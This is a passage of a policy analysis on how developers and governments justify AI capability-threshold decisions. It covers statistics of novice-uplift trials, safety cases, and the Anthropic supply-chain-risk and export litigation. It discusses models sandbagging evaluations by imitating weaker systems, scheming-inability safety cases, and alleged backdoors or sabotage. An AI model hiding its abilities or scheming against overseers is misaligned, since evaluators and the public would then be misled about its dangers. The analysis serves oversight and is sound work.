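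3. Does the writer deal with contrary evidence? In Portland Cement the EPA lost because it ignored a critic's arithmetic, and under State Farm an explanation fails if it contradicts the evidence. Contrary evidence includes disagreement among the developer's own staff and advisers.

4. Does the writer connect the evidence to the conclusion and state the uncertainty? This is State Farm's "rational connection". The writer should say which scores would have shown that the model has the ability or lacks it, and whether they chose those scores before seeing the results. The two need not mirror each other. In one of STREAM's sample texts, a score below 60 percent on an easy test is strong evidence against a dangerous ability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it.

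5. Does the writer weigh the alternatives? NHTSA lost in State Farm because it never discussed requiring airbags. Someone who finds "not crossed" should at least consider a cannot-rule-out finding, a delay for more testing, and a release limited to vetted users.

6. Does the writer explain departures from earlier decisions? The Fox case requires this of agencies. Departures will be common, since *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects views of which capability measures are arbitrary to change within months. Running the new test on the old model would give readers a fair comparison.

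7. Does the writer say what would change the conclusion? Case law supports this least directly, although State Farm requires an agency to explain why it acted instead of looking for more evidence. The stronger basis is scientific practice. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what results would have falsified their conclusion, and whether they registered this with an outsider before testing. They also ask for a forecast of how much better prompting and tools might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months.

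A writer can respond to all seven and still tell the reader very little. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms filed under EU law after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The count is rough because a language model did the grading and Brandes checked it, but it is a good reason to grade a rationale on how specific it is.

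### An invented example

In a hypothetical trial, a developer asks 40 people with no laboratory experience to plan a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Half of them can search the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Five of the 20 people with only internet access (25 percent) complete the task, compared with nine of the 20 who can also use the model (45 percent).

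The observed gain is 20 percentage points, but groups this small leave a lot to chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.147,

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −9 to +49 points. The results are therefore compatible with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that almost triples their success rate. Even if the true gain were 20 points, a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

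Real studies have similar problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study with groups of 10 and 47 novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

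Suppose the invented developer has two more pieces of evidence. It ran a ten-week trial in a real laboratory, in which 12 of 120 novices in each group completed a harmless stand-in procedure. And two of its five outside advisers believe that the model has crossed the threshold. A weak rationale for "not crossed" might read:

> We ran a controlled trial of whether the model helps novices plan dangerous laboratory work and found no statistically significant difference between those who used it and those who did not. Based on all the evidence, our experts concluded that the model does not provide significant help and remains below the threshold. We will continue to monitor its capabilities.

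A strong one might read:

> Our threshold is "significant help" to novices in making a biological weapon. Before testing, we defined this as a rise of at least 10 percentage points in the share of novices who complete our laboratory procedure. In the planning trial, 5 of 20 unaided and 9 of 20 aided novices succeeded, a gain of 20 points (95% interval: −9 to 49). We cannot exclude a large gain in planning, so we assume there is one. In the laboratory trial, 12 of 120 succeeded in each group (interval for the difference: −8 to 8). Since this excludes a gain of 10 points, we find that the model has not crossed the threshold. Two of our five outside advisers disagree because they think ten weeks was too short for the model's help to matter. We gave this less weight because success had levelled off in both groups by week seven. We considered treating the threshold as crossed, or delaying release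 for a larger planning trial. We did neither, because even a large gain in planning would not meet our definition. We cleared our previous model on a planning trial alone, but we now rely on laboratory work because it is closer to the harm. We will withdraw this finding if a later laboratory trial cannot exclude a gain of 10 points. We will repeat the trial within six months, or sooner if we give the model new tools.

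| Question | Weak rationale | Strong rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and its vague words | No. "Significant" has no definition. | Yes. 10 points, fixed before testing. |
| Evidence held at the time | Partly. One trial, without figures. | Yes. Figures for both trials. |
| Contrary evidence | No. Omits the 20-point gain and the two advisers. | Yes. Reports and answers both. |
| Connection and uncertainty | No. Treats a failure to detect help as evidence of no help. | Yes. Relies on the trial that excludes 10 points. |
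| Alternatives | No. | Partly. Ignores a release limited to vetted users. |
| Departures | No. | Yes. Explains the switch to laboratory work. |
| What would change it | No. "Monitor" commits the developer to nothing. | Yes. Names a result and a date. |

The weak rationale's worst fault is statistical. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn against defending a safety claim with "no significant difference", because a small trial will often miss a real effect. They recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers set a limit in advance and must then show that the effect falls within it. They also recommend trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. If that effect were 20 points, the planning trial would have needed about 145 people in each group. The planning trial alone could not have justified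 "not crossed", however well the rationale was written, and the developer should have found that it could not rule out a crossing.

### How the strong rationale can still be wrong

Suppose that a year later, researchers let novices point a camera at their workbench so that the model can correct them as they go, and 30 percent complete the procedure. The model could already use camera input this way when the developer tested it, but the participants in that test only typed questions. The developer reasoned carefully from the evidence it had, but its finding was wrong from the start. A court applying the usual tests would probably have upheld the finding.

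The definition of "significant" could also be wrong. Only 10 percent of unaided novices succeed, so a model could raise the success rate to 19 percent, nearly doubling the number of capable attackers, without reaching the developer's threshold of a 10-point increase.

The model may also have held back during the trials. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) treats evaluators and models as systems that can tell some inputs apart but not others. Mahran proves that a model that makes at least every distinction its evaluator makes can imitate a weaker one, and that no behavioral test can expose an exact imitation. Anyone who argues from behavior alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model cooperated. The developer in the example made this assumption without stating it.

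Finally, the rationale could be false. The text would look the same if the developer had chosen the 10-point mark after seeing the results. Brandes distinguishes whether a record is adequate from whether it is true and whether the decision was right, and shows that a false record can pass every automated check. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly argues that when agencies use AI in their own decisions, their explanations may show only that they can tell a good story, so courts should look for audits instead.

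The strong rationale does make the mistake easier to find, because it shows that the decision depends entirely on the laboratory trial. A skeptic can then ask how the participants used the model, whereas the weak rationale offers nothing specific to question.

### What does not carry over to a private developer

Under State Farm, an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, but no statute tells a developer which factors count when it applies its own threshold. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows the company to justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' risks with those of competitors' models, though its board and a separate body of trustees must then approve the report. Competitors may well be relevant to whether a release is worthwhile, but not to what a model can do, and a good rationale would address the two questions separately. A developer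 could partly make up for the missing statute by publishing in advance the factors it will consider.

Developers also lack opponents to check their findings. The EPA learned of its possible sampling error because a cement manufacturer with money at stake had an engineer check the figures. When a developer finds that a threshold has not been crossed, usually nobody outside the company has seen a draft, and the people who would bear the risk do not know there is anything to contest. The developer could ask someone to write the best case for the opposite finding and then publish its own reply, though an employee would probably be a milder critic than the manufacturer was.

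The most serious difference between a developer and an agency is that the developer profits from finding its model safe. Officials may have political motives, but they rarely earn more by finding a product safe. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Readers therefore have less reason than a court reviewing an agency to accept the stated reasons as the real ones or to defer to predictions. They should care more about whether the developer fixed its cut-offs before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reading that allows the release.

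### Should "not crossed" need more support than "crossed"?

The main argument for asking more of a "not crossed" finding is that a model's success is stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a hardened system once has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been given the wrong prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates a similar imbalance for rare harms. Suppose a tester tries 520 prompts to learn whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A single harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. A clean result multiplies them by 0.77, which is little better than no evidence, and for rarer harms it would be almost no evidence at all.

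Mistakes also differ in severity. A wrong "not crossed" decision could contribute to a catastrophe that harms outsiders, while a wrong "crossed" decision mostly costs the developer money and delays its customers, and the developer can reverse it later. US pesticide law already guards against the more harmful kind of mistake by requiring the EPA to apply an extra tenfold safety margin to protect infants and children unless reliable data show that a less strict limit is safe. In *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), an appeals court accepted the agency's data for dropping that margin for four of seven challenged pesticides, but faulted its explanation for the other three.

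Kaur's imbalance disappears, however, when harm is common. If the question is whether a model misbehaves once in 100 prompts or once in 200, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. Even a run with one harmful answer is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would have given about five. Tests can also overstate danger, because doing well on a test may be much easier than causing harm. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, yet found no significant rise in novices' success in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether biological and chemical evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

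A "crossed" finding can also do damage, particularly when a government makes it and restricts someone else's product. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that a model should be released by default when the government's review period ends, and that officials who want to restrict it longer should have to name their legal authority and state their basis. She also wants a written rationale for every outcome, including permission to proceed. If a "crossed" finding needed hardly any support, cautious developers might declare it for every model, and then nobody would know which models were dangerous.

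How much evidence each finding needs probably depends on who decides. A company judging its own model should need more evidence for "not crossed" than for "crossed", because outsiders bear most of the harm if "not crossed" is wrong, and the company already has strong reasons to avoid a mistaken "crossed". A government that restricts a private product should need at least as much evidence for "crossed" as for "not crossed", unless the legislature has chosen a precautionary rule like the one for pesticides. The seven questions apply in either case.

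### Safety cases

Engineers have a more demanding format for this kind of reasoning, called a safety case. In it, a developer argues that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose, and breaks that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case whose main claim is that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which is close to a "not crossed" finding.

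This structure makes hidden premises easier to see. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list what a developer has to establish in such an argument:

- A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified ways to cause harm with the system.
- A system that fails the team's test tasks could not carry out those plans.
- The system fails the tasks even after extra training on them.
- That training reliably brings out the abilities the system has.
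- The system will remain incapable for as long as the developer deploys it.
- The red team is about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies.

If the hypothetical developer had written its rationale this way, it would have had to claim that its novices got as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, and someone might then have asked about cameras.

Safety cases also list "defeaters", doubts that could undermine a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample list for a company called RobotCorp. One doubt, marked as unresolved, is that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond. Another, marked as open, is that the company gives no derivation for its target of 1 in 10,000. The list lets a reader see which objections the company has not answered.

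Outsiders can use the same structure to attack the argument. Barrett and colleagues (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026) spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One premise was that a system under ordinary oversight would need to be as stealthy as a top human to cause such harm. The reviewers pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. They also criticized the case for not defining "severe harm" or saying what would invalidate the case. Answering the seven questions would have exposed both faults.

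In other respects, a safety case covers less than a threshold rationale should. Its author argues for one conclusion, which invites confirmation bias. The author also doesn't have to compare that conclusion with the option of delay or explain a departure from the last decision. Feakins and colleagues add that engineers build a safety case throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly proposed writing one shortly before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of design decisions made over years, rather than because test flights didn't crash. Engineers call a case that merely ratifies a decision "paper safety", and a threshold rationale written after the release date is fixed could easily become the same.

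## Government judgments about AI models, with and without published reasons

In March 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Courts have examined this judgment more closely than any other the US government has made about an AI model. The department said it worried that Anthropic might sabotage or withhold its model, Claude. It did not claim that Claude had reached a dangerous level of ability, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he ordered the label. Although the label was not a threshold determination, officials had to defend technical claims about an AI model against a company that knew the model better than they did. An agency that declared a model too dangerous to release would be in much the same position.

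### Four pages, written after the announcement

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Under those terms, the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24 Secretary Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, or he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile,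 because the label would have treated Anthropic as a security risk and the act would have treated it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to apply the label. He called the decision "final" and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

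The written reasons came afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, completed a four-page memorandum. Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. Anthropic received a letter with the result on Wednesday but saw the memorandum only after it sued.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company felt the department had crossed one of its lines. He added that the model might contain hidden backdoors, that it might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He wrote that the risk had become unacceptable partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

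### Why the reasons failed

Lin applied the State Farm test and the rule against pretext from the census case, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the memorandum's core technical claims were mistaken. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department's systems, the company cannot alter the model, shut it down or see how the department uses it. The model does not change on its own. Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone installs it. The department offered no evidence against this account. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had shown it the memorandum before acting.

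The department then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The department's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern".

A shift like this doesn't prove bad faith, since an agency may discover a mistake and still have another good reason. Michael had mentioned future versions in his memorandum, so the argument was not wholly new. But it was a minor point there, and nobody can tell whether Hegseth would have imposed the label for that reason alone.

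The department also failed to discuss alternatives. The statute Lin was applying, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier only after he determines in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth asserted that no such measures were available, but the department discussed none in its file, and he sent the committees six identical letters that left out the required discussion.

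One obvious alternative was for the department to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The department's lawyers replied that this would not deal with Anthropic's work as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed out that Michael had never mentioned subcontractors and that the ordinary rules appeared to cover them anyway. The department failed to discuss an obvious alternative, as the car-safety regulator in State Farm did when it ignored airbags, but here Congress had expressly ordered the discussion.

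The timing also cast doubt on the stated reasons. An official may begin with a preferred outcome, and in Biden v. Texas (2022) the Supreme Court accepted a decision by an agency whose leader had made his preference known, partly because the agency then spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post. Every document offered in support of the label dated from March 2 or 3 or came from the litigation, except a vendor's report of February 26, which did not support the alleged risks. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found it hard to believe that Michael regarded the same company as an unacceptable threat, and concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

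The department made this an unusually easy case. A more careful agency would have waited a few weeks and asked its intelligence office for the risk assessment, as the department's regulations required. It would have considered and rejected two or three alternatives and left out the complaints about the press. Lin would still have ruled against it on the meaning of the statute, because she read "sabotage" and "subvert" as covert acts, and Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly. But she would have had much more trouble calling the reasons arbitrary, even if the real motive had been the same.

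### National security as an answer

The government argued that the court should be at its most deferential because predicting supply-chain risk is part of the department's special expertise. Lin agreed that she owed deference on national security, but held that deference could not justify upholding a decision for which the department had no articulable basis. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that by April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas.

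The government had a better argument, which was that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model. A supplier could hide a harmful change in a new version, and the department would have to trust it not to. Lin replied that this was equally true of every supplier. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box", so the only difference was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, largely because of what the company said in public.

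Lin also relied on the department's testing of each new version, since the department had produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate. That part of her answer depends on a thin record, and a better-prepared agency might overcome it. Such an agency could cite research like Mahran's proof that no behavioral test can expose an exact imitation, and explain why one supplier was more likely than others to exploit that weakness. A judge would then have an explanation to defer to.

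On the free-speech claim, the department said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted revenge. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years before the department raised a supply-chain concern, and the penalties came the day after the company's public refusal. She thought the continued negotiations showed that officials were content to make a quiet deal after making a public example of the company.

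### Notice and unclassified evidence

Lin separately held that the department had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by acting without notice. She took the rule from the D.C. Circuit. In National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State (NCRI, 2001), that court found that the State Department had complied with the statute but violated the Constitution when it designated an Iranian opposition group as a foreign terrorist organization. In Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense, decided nine days before Lin's ruling, the court applied the same reasoning to a company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies".

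Under this rule, a government that plans to label an organization a national-security risk must first notify it, disclose the unclassified material it intends to rely on, and let it reply at least in writing. The government need not disclose classified evidence. It may act first and hear objections later if it shows a specific need for urgency, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group would move its money before officials could freeze it. The rule applies only if the organization has a legally protected interest. In Hesai, it was enough that the label damaged the company's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts.

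The rule would suit AI thresholds fairly well. An agency about to declare a model dangerous could send the developer its unclassified test results and allow a few days for corrections. The developer's engineers would quickly catch an error like Michael's belief that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model. But the rule protects only developers whose models are labeled dangerous. If an agency wrongly finds a model safe, the developer loses nothing, and the people at risk have no right to be notified. Foreign developers may have no due process rights.

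The usual remedy is also mild. In NCRI and Hesai, the D.C. Circuit sent the decisions back without cancelling them, so the labels stayed in force while the government supplied the missing process. The Department of War asked Lin to do the same. She refused because she had found substantive as well as procedural errors, and because the government could not identify any harm from the five months her preliminary order had suspended the label. She decided to cancel the label and issue a permanent injunction. The department remained free to stop using Claude and to end its contracts by lawful means.

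### The same label under another statute

Hegseth had based the label on two statutes, and Lin reviewed only one of them. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic asked that court to suspend the label while the case was pending, and on April 8 three judges refused. The Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the litigation, quotes their comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

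Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might be reason enough. Lin later rejected much the same argument because it would apply to any AI company that an official distrusted.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, those two judges upheld the label over the third's dissent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, quotes the opinion at length. The two courts agreed on little beyond the basic chronology.

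| Issue | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Evidence of risk | No articulable basis for expecting sabotage | "Ample support", including past refusals of government tasks |
| Less intrusive measures | A bare statement that none exist is not enough | Hegseth could choose a "clean break" |
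| Lack of advance notice | A serious error | Harmless, because Anthropic later replied and lost |
| Motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Label cancelled | Label upheld, 2–1 |

The wording of the statutes explains much of this. The D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the company came close to meeting the definition on undisputed facts. Michael's mistake about remote access therefore mattered much less. The majority reasoned that the department would need new versions of Claude, each shaped by Anthropic's training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept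 the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, largely repeats Henderson's objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to narrower threats.

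The disagreement over the 2018 act matters to anyone drafting a law on dangerous models, whichever side is right, because a court can test an agency's reasons closely only if the statute makes the agency prove something that could be false. If a statute let an agency restrict "any model that could assist an attacker", almost every capable model would qualify on undisputed facts, and the agency would have very little left to explain.

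Both laws require a written determination that less intrusive measures "are not reasonably available", so the statutes' definitions do not explain the disagreement about alternatives. Lin treated an unexplained assertion as a failure to make that determination. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth wanted to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every use contractors might make of Claude. On that view, an agency can dismiss all the alternatives together because studying them would take time, and the requirement does little to restrain the agency.

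The courts also disagreed about the value of a late hearing. The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, and it may well have been right in practice, since officials often reach the same result the second time, as the SEC did after Chenery. The 2018 act also expressly allows an agency to delay notice in an emergency.

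But Hegseth had said publicly in February that his decision was final, and a reply after such an announcement is much less likely to change anyone's mind. In Hesai, about five weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had refused to presume that a chance to respond before the decision would have had no effect.

The two rulings can coexist, because the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute. One label is void, but the other still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. Neither dispute is over. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its challenge, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon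 Label*, 2026). The full court had not acted by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

### An export restriction without published reasons

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter restricting two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export-control law. The department partly eased the restriction on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30. It published no reasons for any of these steps.

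The restriction was closer to a threshold determination than the supply-chain label was, because it applied to particular models rather than to everything a supplier sold. Without published reasons, an outsider can't tell why it ended. Anthropic might have added safeguards or lobbied well, new tests might have lowered the department's estimate of the danger, or the original judgment might have been wrong. How the department is likely to treat the next model depends on which explanation is correct. Under the Fox case, an agency that reversed itself within 18 days would normally have to acknowledge the change and explain it.

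Export-control law removes that obligation. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review, including section 706, the source of the arbitrary-and-capricious test. In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a Commerce Department trade blacklist. Because ordinary review was unavailable, the company had to show that the department had clearly exceeded its statutory power. The D.C. Circuit found that the company was unlikely to meet that standard and refused to suspend the listing.

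The exemption does not bar constitutional claims. A developer could still argue that an export restriction was retaliation for its speech, or that it had a right to notice. Anthropic won on both grounds before Lin, and neither depended on the Administrative Procedure Act. The notice claim would be harder to win in an export case, because a private letter may not damage a company's reputation and the Supreme Court held more than a century ago that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. A restriction that also stopped a company from serving American customers might be easier to challenge.

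The export restriction lasted 18 days, so even full judicial review would have come too late to help much. Lin issued her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a federal court, and the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to decide whether to suspend the other label. When a decision is this short-lived, the reasons officials give at the time may be the only check on it.

Congress had sensible grounds for keeping most export disputes out of court. These disputes often involve foreign policy and intelligence, and a slow procedure would let the goods leave before it finished. Those grounds support limiting lawsuits, but they don't show that officials should avoid writing down their reasons or telling the company what they are. Following De Mooy's proposal that officials name their legal authority and state their basis would have taken the Commerce Department perhaps a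 page. The most useful addition would have been the condition for lifting the restriction, so that Anthropic knew what to fix and others could later judge whether it had.

### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates something much closer to a government capability threshold. It requires several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

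The order attaches few consequences to the designation. The agencies must design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get it early. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models. That limit applies only to powers under the order, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export-control powers, which come from a separate statute.

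The order gave the agencies until August 1 to set up the benchmark and the framework, but did not require them to publish either one. They may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to give a developer reasons, hear its objections, report to Congress or reconsider. The order also says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. This arrangement does not answer the first of the seven questions for a written rationale, because nobody outside the process can tell what ability makes a model "covered".

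A developer who disagreed with a designation would probably have no case. Courts review only final agency actions, which generally must have legal consequences, and a label that triggers a voluntary program has none. The developer might have a case if another agency used the designation to refuse contracts or restrict exports. Lin took a practical view of finality when the Department of War defended Hegseth's post on X. The department conceded that no statute allowed him to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant it. She held that the post was still a final decision because it told companies to comply immediately and the department had the power to punish those that did not.

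The designation's weak consequences are also the best defense of the order. A developer loses little by showing a model to the NSA for 30 days, so it may not need the protections that a license applicant would. But the designation affects others too, including hospitals, banks and utilities, which may depend on the early access that trusted partners receive. If the NSA wrongly decides that a model falls below the threshold, these organizations will have less time to repair their systems before attackers can use the model, and they will not know that anyone made a decision.

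### How much needs to stay secret

Officials have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A published cyber benchmark could show attackers which techniques the government fears most, and might reveal unrepaired flaws. Developers could train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. Some evidence may come from spying on hackers or foreign laboratories. An official may also have only two days before a release, when preparing a public document could take a month.

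These arguments justify keeping test questions, working attacks and intelligence sources secret. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the description of the threshold, the general kind of test, the legal authority or the result. Officials also tend to claim more secrecy than they need. The Department of War argued that section 3252 allowed it to limit disclosure, but it later filed its entire administrative record on the court's public docket. The memorandum it had kept from Anthropic in March was weak, and as far as anyone could tell, secrecy had only shielded it from criticism.

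Secret reasons are still better than none. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former government lawyer, argued in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that officials who must justify classified decisions to one another, to Congress or to a court can gain many of the benefits of public reasons. An NSA analyst can notice a gap in the reasoning as easily when drafting a classified document as a public one, and the reasons can bind the agency later if someone inside keeps the old files and is willing to raise them. Secrecy weakens outside testing most, because testing requires a reader with access, expertise and a motive to disagree, and few people with a security clearance have all three.

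Publishing unclassified criteria would be the easiest improvement. OpenAI describes its Critical level of cyber capability in ordinary language, and the NSA could describe what counts as a covered frontier model in the same way while keeping its test questions secret. Developers could then roughly predict how the agency would treat a new model, and outsiders could ask why it had changed the criteria. Outsiders still could not check whether the agency had applied the criteria correctly to a particular model.

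Giving reasons to the developer alone would catch more mistakes. The Hesai rule already requires this for unclassified evidence in some cases, and company staff with clearances could see more. But developers object only to findings that hurt them, so they have very little reason to correct an agency that underestimates their models rather than overestimating them. Private exchanges can also turn into bargaining, and other developers would learn nothing about how the agency applies its threshold.

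A redacted summary would let outsiders see at least the outline of the argument. But the official who removes the secret passages can also remove embarrassing ones, and may replace the rest with phrases that would fit any model. To guard against this, a cleared reviewer from outside the deciding office could read both versions and certify that the summary is fair. The STREAM standard includes a similar arrangement for when developers withhold hazardous biological details.

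Requirements to report to Congress have been weaker in practice than they look on paper. Hegseth's six identical letters lacked the discussion that the law required, and the committees did not ask for it. Members of Congress can demand classified briefings and cut budgets, but they are busy, and no company or citizen can make them read a report. The omission mattered in the end because Anthropic sued and Lin counted it as a ground for cancelling the label. A reporting duty is probably much more effective when someone outside Congress can enforce it.

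These measures work better together. An agency could write a full classified rationale before deciding, give the developer the unclassified part and a short time to respond, and send the whole document to the relevant committees. It could then publish a page stating the criterion, the legal authority, the kind of evidence and the finding. The page could also say whether the agency found that the model crossed the threshold or only that it could not rule this out. In an emergency, the agency could restrict the model first and explain afterwards.

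The emergency route would need a deadline, because otherwise the agency would soon treat every decision as an emergency. De Mooy's idea of release by default could apply here too, so that an urgent restriction would lapse unless the agency published its page in time. Under a 14-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to publish its reasons by June 26, the day it eased the restriction, or let the restriction expire.

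## Laws that require reasons about AI thresholds

The Commerce Department could restrict two of Anthropic's models without publishing a reason because no statute required one. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require some written explanation of AI risks, though mostly from developers rather than governments. The laws differ in how much explanation a developer must give and in whether any official can reject it.

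### The EU's presumption and how a provider can rebut it

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. According to *Article 51*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

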